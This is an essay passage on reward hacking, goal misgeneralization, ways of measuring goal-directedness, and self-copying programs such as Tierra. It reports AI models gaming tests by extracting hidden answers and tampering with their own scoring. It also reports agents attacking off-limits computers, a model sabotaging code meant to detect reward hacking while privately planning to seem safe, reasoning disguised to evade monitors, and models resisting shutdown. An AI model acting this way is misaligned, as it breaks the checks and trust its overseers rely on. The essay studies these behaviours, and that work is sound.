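If the program has only a fixed list of policies to choose from, however, a useful unhackable proxy exists in all but some special cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) confirms this, restating the theorem for that case with a correction.

The definition is strict because it depends only on whether a better score *could* accompany a worse result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues. They start from a reference policy, such as the program's behaviour before training, and consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking means that the policy with the best possible proxy score earns less true reward than the reference policy, so the designers would have been better off not training at all.

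Skalse and colleagues cite a study that built proxy rewards by hand for nine tasks and found reward hacking in five of them.

### The arithmetic of a proxy

Social scientists knew about this problem long before language models existed. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives the example of judging scientists by how many papers they publish, which encourages them to split one good paper into several thin ones.

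A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an attempt's score is the sum of its true value and its gaming, meaning whatever raises the score without being useful to anyone. The two are independent and follow bell curves, with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 for true value and 4 for gaming.

The variance of the score is then 1 + 4 = 5, and true value contributes a fifth of it. So if an attempt scores above average, we should expect a fifth of its advantage to be true value and the rest to be gaming. If training raises the average score by 5 points, for example by keeping roughly the highest-scoring 3% of attempts, about 1 point is true value and 4 are gaming. Animal breeders use the same calculation to estimate how much of a hen's high egg count her daughters will inherit.

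How much of the difference in scores comes from gaming depends on how much the attempts still differ in true value. Early in training, some programs crash and others work, so the best scores mostly go to the best programs. Later, nearly every attempt at a familiar task works, and a working program can't become much more correct, so the remaining differences in score come mainly from gaming.

| Variance of true value | Variance of gaming | True value in a 5-point gain | Gaming in a 5-point gain |
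|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 5.0 |

A designer who watches only the score sees the same five points in every row. (The table assumes that the opportunities for gaming stay the same. Designers can reduce them by fixing loopholes, which is the equivalent of moving back up the table.)

In this model true value never falls, but in real training it sometimes does. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. True value can fall only if gaming reduces it, as a hen's aggression reduced the number of eggs her cage-mates laid. Suppose the variances are 1 and 4 again, but attempts with more gaming tend to have less true value, with a correlation of −0.6. When the score rises by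 5 points, gaming then rises by about 5.4 and true value falls by about 0.4.

The designers' preferences are the same in all these examples. Forecasting what training will produce requires knowing what raises the score and how much of that is still available.

### Cheating by frontier models

By 2025, reward hacking had become common among the most capable language models. METR, an organisation that tests such models, tried different wordings of the same task, and Rogero reproduces the results. The model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, and adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference. The rate fell only to 70% when METR added "Please do not reward hack" or told the model that researchers would use its work to fight Alzheimer's disease. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%. Some of these differences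 may be chance, but no wording came close to stopping the behaviour. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports separate tests of five models, in which OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often despite instructions not to.

A year later, cheating was frequent enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements, the "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

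| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The estimate therefore ranges from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. It also thinks that the wording of tasks affects how often models cheat. ("Cheating" here means exploiting a bug or using a forbidden strategy, whatever the model's reasons.)

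In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers.

Models seem to cheat more on difficult tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that judges the result. According to Rogero, Thaman found that models that behave well on the standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions.

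The selection criterion would lead us to expect this. Suppose a program cheats in 1% of its attempts, and cheating passes the test 80% of the time. Each round of training keeps only the attempts that passed, and the program's next attempts have the same mix of cheating and honest work as the ones kept. If the task is easy and honest attempts pass 75% of the time, cheating has hardly any advantage, and after three rounds it makes up 1.2% of attempts. If the task is hard and honest attempts pass only 10% of the time, the ratio of cheating to honest work grows eightfold each round, and after three rounds 84% of attempts are cheating, although the designers wanted honest work in both cases.

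More capable models don't always cheat more. Of the three sources Rogero compares, two found that they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and the third found the opposite. Another AI model reviewed 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the coding test SWE-bench Pro, and judged that Claude had looked up a known answer for 63% of its successful solutions. The figure is approximate because an AI model did the judging.

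### How much depends on the test

Two comparisons from late 2026 give very different impressions of the leading models. In the first, CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety left a file containing the answer where a model would come across it. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports cheating rates ranging from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. The instructions didn't expressly forbid using the file, so some of what CheatBench counts as cheating might be considered resourceful in an office. But one of Anthropic's Opus models, after failing seven times to design a protein, wrote that it shouldn't look at another agent's results and then opened them.

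How often a model cheated also depended on the task. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of games but in every task that involved writing a complex report or answering knowledge questions. A single cheating rate for a model is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do on a different task.

The AI security company Gray Swan published the second comparison in December. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a hacking rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios for GPT-6.2, a later version of Astra, and 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models. Grok 4.7 hacked in 50.9% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

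Astra's rates of 48.2% and 0.8% come from different versions and tests, so they don't measure an improvement. Still, the gap between companies in Gray Swan's results suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce reward hacking when they try. That fits Boudry and Friederich's view that developers will breed unwanted traits out of AI.

A low rate could also mean that the remaining cheating is harder to see. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become *more* worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Some evidence suggests that training can have this effect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Rogero cites research in which developers penalised models for reasoning that mentioned hacking. The models could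 learn to disguise their reasoning and continue hacking.

Hand weeding had much the same effect on barnyard grass. Asking which kinds of cheating would survive a penalty helps predict what the penalty will do.

### Seeking reward and having been rewarded

People describe these results either as the model seeking reward or as training having selected whatever behavior scored well. The second description is about what happened during training, and it doesn't require the model to have any goal or to know that a score exists.

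OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition applies whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself.

Many cases need only the second description. Rogero mentions a program that learned to detect pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more cases. It did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. No one would think the program was seeking a reward, especially since its developers trained it only on labelled examples, without reinforcement learning.

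The goblins that began to appear in ChatGPT's answers in 2026 are another case. OpenAI had trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, and the scoring program happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model mentioned them more, and OpenAI then used some of its answers to train later models, which picked up the habit. Training selected for answers that scored well, and that explains the habit completely. Saying that ChatGPT wanted reward would wrongly suggest that it would stop mentioning goblins once they no longer raised its score.

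Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a distinction by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist between two kinds of AI misbehaviour. The first is like a reflex. For example, a chatbot may open an answer with a line that sounds like an advertisement, presumably because human raters once liked it, and keep doing so however often a user complains. The second kind consists of many steps that make sense only as a way to reach some result, and it changes when the route to that result changes.

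One way to test this is to tell a model that the grader now wants something else, which should change its behaviour if it seeks reward but make little difference if it only has habits that once scored well. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, tried this with o3. According to Rogero, they trained the model to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grader preferred, then looked at what it did when those preferences conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and did so more as training went on. Knowing that training selected whatever scored isn't enough to predict that changing a model's belief about the grader will change what it does.

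The strongest evidence comes from a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 tasks known to be hackable, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The model tampered with its own scoring and, in simulations, attacked outside computers that its instructions had put off limits to get an answer key. But it behaved well when there was no visible grader or no way to score by misbehaving. According to Astral Codex Ten, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded.

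The request was the same both times, and only the grader had changed. Training had selected the disposition to find the grader and satisfy it, which is what people mean by seeking reward. The training history explains how the model came to have this disposition, and the disposition helps predict what the model will do in situations that training never included.

Heylighen borrows a useful idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who called such internal stand-ins "vicarious selectors". An animal that spits out a bitter berry doesn't have to wait for natural selection to kill the animals that swallow poison, because its sense of taste does the selecting in advance. A model that works out what the grader will accept, and discards other plans, has something similar. The boat going in circles apparently didn't. (Heylighen himself thinks that language models take their goals from users' prompts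 and have none of their own.)

The evidence for reward-seeking has limits. Qi and colleagues found no sign that their model pursued reward beyond the task at hand or tried to preserve itself. They also chose the worst training tasks they could, so an ordinary model may seek reward less consistently. A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence than its response to a change of grader. Thaman found explicit reasoning in 72% of hacking episodes, but the model often presented the hack as a legitimate solution, and training may have reinforced such explanations along with the hacks.

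Reward doesn't explain all reward hacking, either. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed reward hacking by Anthropic's Claude but didn't demonstrate it. The models' rate of hacking then rose or fell, depending on the texts. No hack earned a score in that training, so selection for high scores can't explain the change. The researchers present the result as preliminary.

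For most real incidents, outsiders can't tell how far either description applies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. That access would let them change the grader and see what happens.

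### A purpose that nobody had

Boudry regards reward hacking as a familiar worry and denies that it makes AI selfish. In such cases, he argues, the technology's supposed purposes "still derive from human adversaries with bad intentions". For deceptive AI to evolve in a truly Darwinian way, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would have to be heritable and an advantage in the environment where selection takes place. He thinks it is a disadvantage, because companies retrain models that behave deceptively.

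The problem with the first argument is that reward hacking can happen without an adversary. The engineer who wrote the tests and the customer both wanted working code. A company might like to advertise an inflated test score, but it can't sell many coding assistants that rig their customers' tests. Nobody wanted the boat to go in circles, either. The cigarette maker wanted people to keep smoking, but nobody involved in these cases of reward hacking wanted the result.

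By Millikan's definition, the hack still has a selected purpose, which is to raise the score. Training made earlier hacks more frequent because they raised it. So the hack is more like the green stems of barnyard grass than the potatoes' accidental poison, except that people controlled the whole process by which it spread.

Boudry's Darwinian standard is also easier to meet inside training than he suggests. In the hard-task example, cheating outcompeted honest work over three rounds because later attempts resembled earlier ones and cheating passed more often. Selection took place in the environment of the test, where cheating was an advantage.

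His claim about the systems themselves is better supported. A way of behaving spreads during training, and it may well harm the model that has it, since developers can withdraw a model that cheats. The *t* haplotype similarly spreads among mice while harming the mouse that carries it. A hack can therefore be selfish in Dawkins's narrow sense without the model doing anything for its own survival, which fits Qi and colleagues' model, where self-preservation was absent. So reward hacking, by itself, is poor evidence for Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems will promote their own spread.

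That would change if cheating helped a model get chosen. Developers choose which version to release partly by test scores, and customers use published scores to decide which model to buy. A version that cheated without anyone noticing would score higher than an honest version of equal ability, so it would be more likely to be released, used and imitated. Developers have reason to prevent this, but they can only do so if they detect the cheating before comparing scores.

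## Whether a trained AI model has a goal of its own

Suppose developers catch every cheat, and the score measures exactly what they want. The model they end up with may still pursue something else. People who ask what a trained model is for could be asking about any of three things:

- what its designers wanted it to do
- what the selection criterion rewarded during training
- what the model itself heads for, including in situations that training never covered

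The boat that went in circles did what the score rewarded, which was not what its designers wanted. A system is harder to predict when the reward matches what its designers want but the system still does something else.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and dodges monsters and pits to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was ten points for reaching the coin, which was exactly what the designers wanted the agent to do.

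Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in other places. The agent got past the obstacles as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Both "it wants the coin" and "it goes right" fit the agent's behavior during training, but only the second fit its behavior in the new levels. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not.

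Counting how often the agent got the coin would have hidden the failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Under Millikan's definition, the habit of running right has the purpose of reaching the coin, because training strengthened the habit for leading there. In the new levels it fails at that purpose, much as a deaf ear fails at hearing. Knowing what had been selected for was the key to predicting what would happen with barnyard grass and reward hacks, but it leads to the wrong prediction for this agent. Langosco and colleagues compare the agent with human beings, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who mostly care about things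 like food and love.

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner explains that reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, whether or not anything inside the program represents points or coins. A system trained with reward therefore does not necessarily seek reward.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. It kept relying on the location after training had included cheese in a range of nearby squares, and stopped only when that range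 was fairly large.

"It goes right" is also just one description that fits. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent had two trained parts, one that chose its moves and one that estimated how many points each situation was worth. The estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So the part that chose moves had learned to go right, the part that estimated points had learned to give high values near the wall, and neither had learned much about coins. Even in a program this small, "the system's own goal" may not refer to a single thing.

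### Telling a goal from a reflex

The agent that runs right could have learned little more than to hold down one key, and few people would call that a goal. The maze agent is a better candidate, because it often has to move away from a corner to reach it.

Suppose we are watching such an agent and have two models of it. In the goal model, the agent is heading for the top right corner and takes the shortest route nine times in ten. In the reflex model, it goes up or right whenever it can, nine times in ten. Where the shortest route goes up or right, both models predict the same move, so watching the agent doesn't help us choose between them. They differ at a junction where the agent could go up but the shortest route leads down. There, the probability of going down is 0.9 under the goal model and 0.1 under the reflex model, so each time the agent goes down, the odds in favour of the goal model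 grow ninefold. If we began with even odds, three such moves would raise them to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If the agent then went up at a fourth such junction, the odds would fall to 81 to 1.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) developed this idea into a general test. They present it as a formal version of Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its mechanism and by its goals. Their test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" chooses each move based only on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons, with some chance of error at each step. The test calculates how probable the observed path is under each description and compares the two. The odds below follow from their figures.

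| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon that is hard to reach, in 66 steps instead of the shortest 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The winding path gives stronger evidence of a goal than the straight one, even though it was longer and so less efficient. A simple reflex would hardly ever have reached a balloon that was so hard to get to.

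The test can also count against a purpose that seems natural to attribute. One of the paths follows the walls, and the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts it much better than any of the goals on the list, even though whatever made the path seems to want to avoid bumping into walls. The test can also favor a goal for a system that only reacts to what is in front of it. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move from the current board without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of that part than a list of its internal numbers.

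Whether the observer judges something to be an agent or a device depends on which goals and reflexes the observer has thought of. For example, one path headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The observer strongly favoured the device description when assuming that an agent never changes its goal, but favoured the agent description just as strongly when allowing for an occasional change. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

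Langosco and colleagues used the same test to separate two kinds of failure in a small grid. Both programs scored badly, but the first could still navigate well and kept going to the place where its goal used to be. The test put the probability that it was an agent above 99.9%. The probability was only 7% for the second program, which had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started from anywhere else.

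### How much of a goal

A mouse that usually goes towards the cheese seems to want cheese to some extent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure that extent by how much better we can predict the mouse if we assume it wants cheese than if we assume it moves at random.

Suppose the cheese is to the left or the right of the mouse, which goes towards it 80% of the time. The best cheese-seeking model gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8, and a random model gives it 0.5. Prediction scores use the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, averaged over many moves:

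- cheese-seeking model: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- random model: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and one that moved at random would score 0. These numbers measure evidence. After 24 moves, the 80% mouse will typically have given us odds of about 100 to 1 that it isn't moving at random, whereas a perfect mouse would do so in seven. (A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because the measure doesn't distinguish seeking from shunning.)

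A system can't get a positive score for something it has no influence over. Easy goals also produce lower scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as reaching the goal in a small grid world, a perfect player's score fell because more ways of moving would also have done well.

CoinRun shows a weakness in the measure, which covers only the situations the system actually meets. In the training levels, the coin-seeking model predicted the agent's behaviour very well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a true goal from one that merely coincided with it, and that doing so may require changing the environment and observing the result. They also warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little, because nearly any behaviour looks purposeful if the supposed goal is to behave in exactly that way.

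The philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that goes after a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. One can always add another detail to the goal, such as whether cream cheese or cheese tomorrow would do, and no set of observations will decide between all the versions. With two mice, each may be reacting to what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, they say, because someone still has to decide which internal states count as which goal. They conclude that a goal-directedness score only measures how well some formal model fits the system.

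They are right that a score is relative to a list of candidates, but this is less damaging than it sounds. The test with the passable wall settled whether the CoinRun agent was going right or going to the wall, which was the difference that mattered for predicting its behavior. We can usually test the descriptions we care about against each other, even if we can never be sure that we have thought of every possible description.

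### Language models with a task to do

Language models usually get their goals from whoever writes the prompt. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue such a goal. They gave models a simulated set of blocks and asked them to build the tallest tower they could from two of the blocks. The models could measure any block as often as they liked, but each measurement was slightly inaccurate, so a careful builder would measure each block several times.

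The score compares what a model achieved with what it could have achieved. Suppose two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model would average 18 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it does when measuring is its only task. If its actual towers average 17 cm, it has gained 2 of the possible 3 cm and scores 0.67. A model with poor abilities can therefore still score 1 if it uses them fully.

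Most models fell short. Every one of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro even noted that it should probably measure each block several times, and then carried on after measuring each one once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. (They date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have replaced them.)

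A low score could mean that a model is not very goal-directed, or that it is also pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with patient measuring. Their test covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a more specific influence that competed with the prompt. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move through grids to a marked square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still nearly always reached the square, but it picked up the key in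 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time.

The model made detours for keys, although nobody had asked it to collect them. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training text that keys go with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. Langosco and colleagues had seen similar behavior in an agent that earned points only for opening chests. It had trained where keys were scarce, and where keys were plentiful it went out of its way to collect far more than it could use. That agent learned the habit through reward, while the language model probably picked it up from text. In both cases, the causal explanation that keys used to go with success predicts the detours as well as "it wants keys" does,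 and it also explains where the want came from.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a second program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly, but showed the positions of the model and the goal somewhat imprecisely. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been sensible on the reconstructed one, so the model may often have been pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate map of the grid. Some of those matches must be due to chance, though, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. Simple attempts to change the model's behaviour by editing this internal activity also failed, so it isn't clear that the model used the map to choose its moves.

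### Permission to cheat

Collecting a useless key does no harm, but in November 2025 Anthropic published a more worrying result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers told a model about some ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to make a program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed. As the researchers expected, the model learned to cheat.

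The model also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned privately in about half of its answers about how to appear safe while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but not in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

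The researchers repeated the training, this time telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

Neither the designers' wishes nor the selection criterion can explain that difference, because the designers wanted honest code and the tests rewarded the same tricks both times. Only the way the instructions described the cheating changed. There are at least three accounts of what the model had learned.

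One possible explanation is that the model had acquired a goal, such as getting high scores by any means. This fits the sabotage, because a better detector would make cheating harder. But cheating earned the same scores when it was permitted, so it should have produced the same goal and much the same sabotage.

Another possible explanation is that the model had acquired a self-image. It was trained on a great deal of human writing, in which characters who cheat at work also tend to lie and bear grudges. If training kept making it cheat against instructions, the model may have come to act like that sort of character. When the model is told it may cheat, cheating no longer implies that it is that sort of character, just as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar.

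The last of these is a learned association and involves no self. Forbidden cheating and other bad behaviour occur together in text, so strengthening one in a model strengthens the other. Permitted cheating occurs alongside different behaviour.

The permission result counts against the first account, at least in its simple form, but is consistent with the other two. An experiment could distinguish between those two by training a model to write stories in which someone else does the same forbidden cheating. The spread should mostly disappear if it comes from the model's self-image, because the model would have learned nothing about itself, but should persist if it comes from an association.

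Whichever account is right, the goal people attribute to the model affects how they respond to its behavior. Someone who thought the model only wanted high scores would have tried to stop the cheating and would have had no reason to try allowing it.

### Whether a goal needs something at stake

Boudry thinks none of this involves goals in the sense that should frighten us. He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are stable drives tied to a sense of self and to self-preservation, from the "goals" of software, which are narrow targets that depend on context. Unlike a gene, a language model in use has nothing at stake, since deceiving a user doesn't affect how many copies of it there will be. He therefore thinks the model only appears to deceive, much as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to love.

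This seems too strict as a condition for having goals at all. A mule is almost always sterile, so no future mules depend on whether it finds hay, but it still wants hay. Boudry could reply that the mule inherited its hunger from horses and donkeys whose descendants did depend on their finding food. But then the requirement is a history of selection, which trained models also have.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of AI, offers a better defence of the distinction. In a passage Boudry quotes, he points out that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that have to survive. Training preserves ways of responding that scored well. An animal's ancestors all had to stay alive long enough to reproduce, so animals evolved a fear of dying along with their other drives. Nothing in the CoinRun agent's training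 would have favoured a wish to keep existing for its own sake. Drexler's point is therefore a good reason not to expect a drive for self-preservation by default, but it does not rule out other goals.

Boudry also writes that AI systems don't want anything "beyond what has been programmed into them". CoinRun is a counterexample, because nobody programmed the agent to prefer the right-hand side and its designers had rewarded something else. His claim that such targets are narrow is better supported, since reaching the end of the level served no further goal for the agent.

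Heylighen traces goals to self-maintenance instead. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself out of food and energy or it dies, so things are good or bad for it. A thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water, while a river in a drought does nothing to find more. He argues that language models make things for people and don't maintain themselves, so nothing is good or bad for them either.

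This account may well explain why things matter to animals, and he also uses it to argue that language models can't suffer. But it treats two differences between the river and the animal as one. The animal has needs, and it also changes its route when something blocks the way. The maze agent has no needs, but it finds its way round walls to a corner. Someone who has to predict or restrain a system will mostly care about the second difference. Heylighen also holds that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from, which allows for preferences that the user never supplied, such as an attraction to a useless key.

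Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, agrees that today's language models have no final goal. He says that such a model contains goals "as a river contains water", because each user brings a new one. He thinks that models that seem to resist being switched off in experiments are imitating the human self-preservation found throughout their training text.

Imitation explains where a disposition came from, but the disposition can still guide behaviour, as it can in a person who picked it up from novels. Researchers could test the imitation explanation on any model whose behaviour alarmed them. If the model is continuing a familiar kind of story, it should resist most when the scene reads like fiction, with a sinister executive and a midnight deadline, and hardly at all when the same shutdown appears as one dull line in a settings file. A model with survival as a goal should react to both,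 provided it understood them.

### "Useful and predictive"

The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, defends describing AI as having drives on practical grounds. Séb Krier, who works at Google, had objected to its assumption that advanced AI must come as "a unitary entity with drives of its own". In the reply Boudry quotes, the group asked how else people are supposed to speak about AI behaviour, and said that engineers in the leading companies talk about their models' motivations because doing so is "useful and predictive".

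That is Dennett's standard, and it is reasonable. But the fact that engineers talk this way is weak evidence that their talk meets it, since people also say that a wall-following robot wants to avoid walls. Stronger evidence would be a case where assuming a goal predicts something that a list of trained habits would not predict, as when Anthropic's reward-seeking model changed its behaviour depending on whether it could see a grader.

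The group also replied that its scenarios include many AIs with many different goals, but Krier was probably asking something else. Boudry takes Krier to be doubting whether even one system has drives coherent enough to make it a single agent. The evidence so far gives that doubt some support. Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in conversation and badly in longer tasks, and the two parts of the CoinRun agent valued different things. Drexler adds that a commercial AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that each run for one small job and then stop.

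A system that behaves inconsistently can still have goals. A smoker who wants to quit has two conflicting goals, and we predict her behavior better by knowing both. A model can be dangerous during the tasks in which it pursues something harmful, even if it is harmless the rest of the time. Inconsistency is mainly a reason to doubt scenarios in which one AI follows a single plan through thousands of separate conversations and jobs.

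Some predictions based on AI drives would come true even if AI had no drives. Theorists have long argued that a system with almost any fixed goal would try to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources. Estep observes that AI companies already do all this for their models. They guard a model's files against theft, pay for its improvement and buy it more chips and electricity, because it earns them money. Someone could therefore have correctly predicted new data centres either from what AI wants or from the companies' business plans alone.

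## Programs and AI personas that copy themselves

Describing programs as selfish should be most useful when they copy themselves and nobody chooses which copies survive. Boudry and Friederich accept this, and they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could be very dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision. Much simpler programs have already evolved in this way inside a simulated computer.

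### Tierra

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer simulation in which programs compete for memory and processing time. He wrote the first program himself. It was 80 instructions long, and according to *Models of Extinction* its only function was to copy itself into a new area of memory. Tierra ran the copies in turn and sometimes introduced random errors. When memory filled up, Tierra removed the oldest programs and those that had made the most mistakes.

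Earlier experiments had failed because the programs were too fragile. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes one in which programs overwrote their neighbours while copying themselves, so every population soon died. Ray stopped programs from writing over one another, but they could still read and run one another's instructions.

The ancestor copied itself in three steps:

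1. It found its own beginning and end, which gave its length.
2. It reserved an empty space of that length.
3. It searched nearby memory for a short pattern that marked the start of its copying routine, then ran the routine to fill the space.

Mutation soon produced a program of only 45 instructions, which had lost the copying routine. When it searched for the pattern that marks this routine, it found the one in a neighbouring program and used the routine there to copy itself. It was a parasite, because it could reproduce only near a longer host.

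Shorter programs take less time to copy. If every program gets equal running time, a parasite of 45 instructions can make 16 copies while a host of 80 makes nine. But when parasites became too common, they ran short of hosts and declined. Some hosts of 79 instructions then evolved resistance. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes "hyper-parasites" that later took processing time from the parasites. If a parasite tried to use a hyper-parasite's copying routine, it copied the hyper-parasite instead.

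Ray hoped Tierra would produce an interesting tree of life and expected to tinker for years before it did, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. We couldn't have predicted a 45-instruction program with no copying routine from his hope, since many other outcomes would have pleased him as much. We can predict more by asking what would help a program get copied. The answer suggests that programs will get shorter, and someone who notices that programs can run their neighbours' code might even predict parasites.

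Ray still influenced the result through the rules. If he had given longer programs proportionally more running time, short programs would have had little advantage. Users have more influence in a related system called Avida. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) explains that programs in Avida reproduce faster if they solve problems the user has set, so the user's wishes predict some of what evolves.

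### Computer viruses

Computer viruses copy themselves on people's computers against the owners' wishes. But *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) says viruses and worms can't evolve. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and a random change to ordinary code usually breaks it.

Boudry calls viruses "constantly mutating", and some do alter their own code. They usually do this with a routine their author included to disguise each copy differently without changing what the virus does. Most of the more important changes come from people writing new versions. A virus's features are therefore easier to predict from its author's aims than the features of Tierra's parasites were from Ray's aims.

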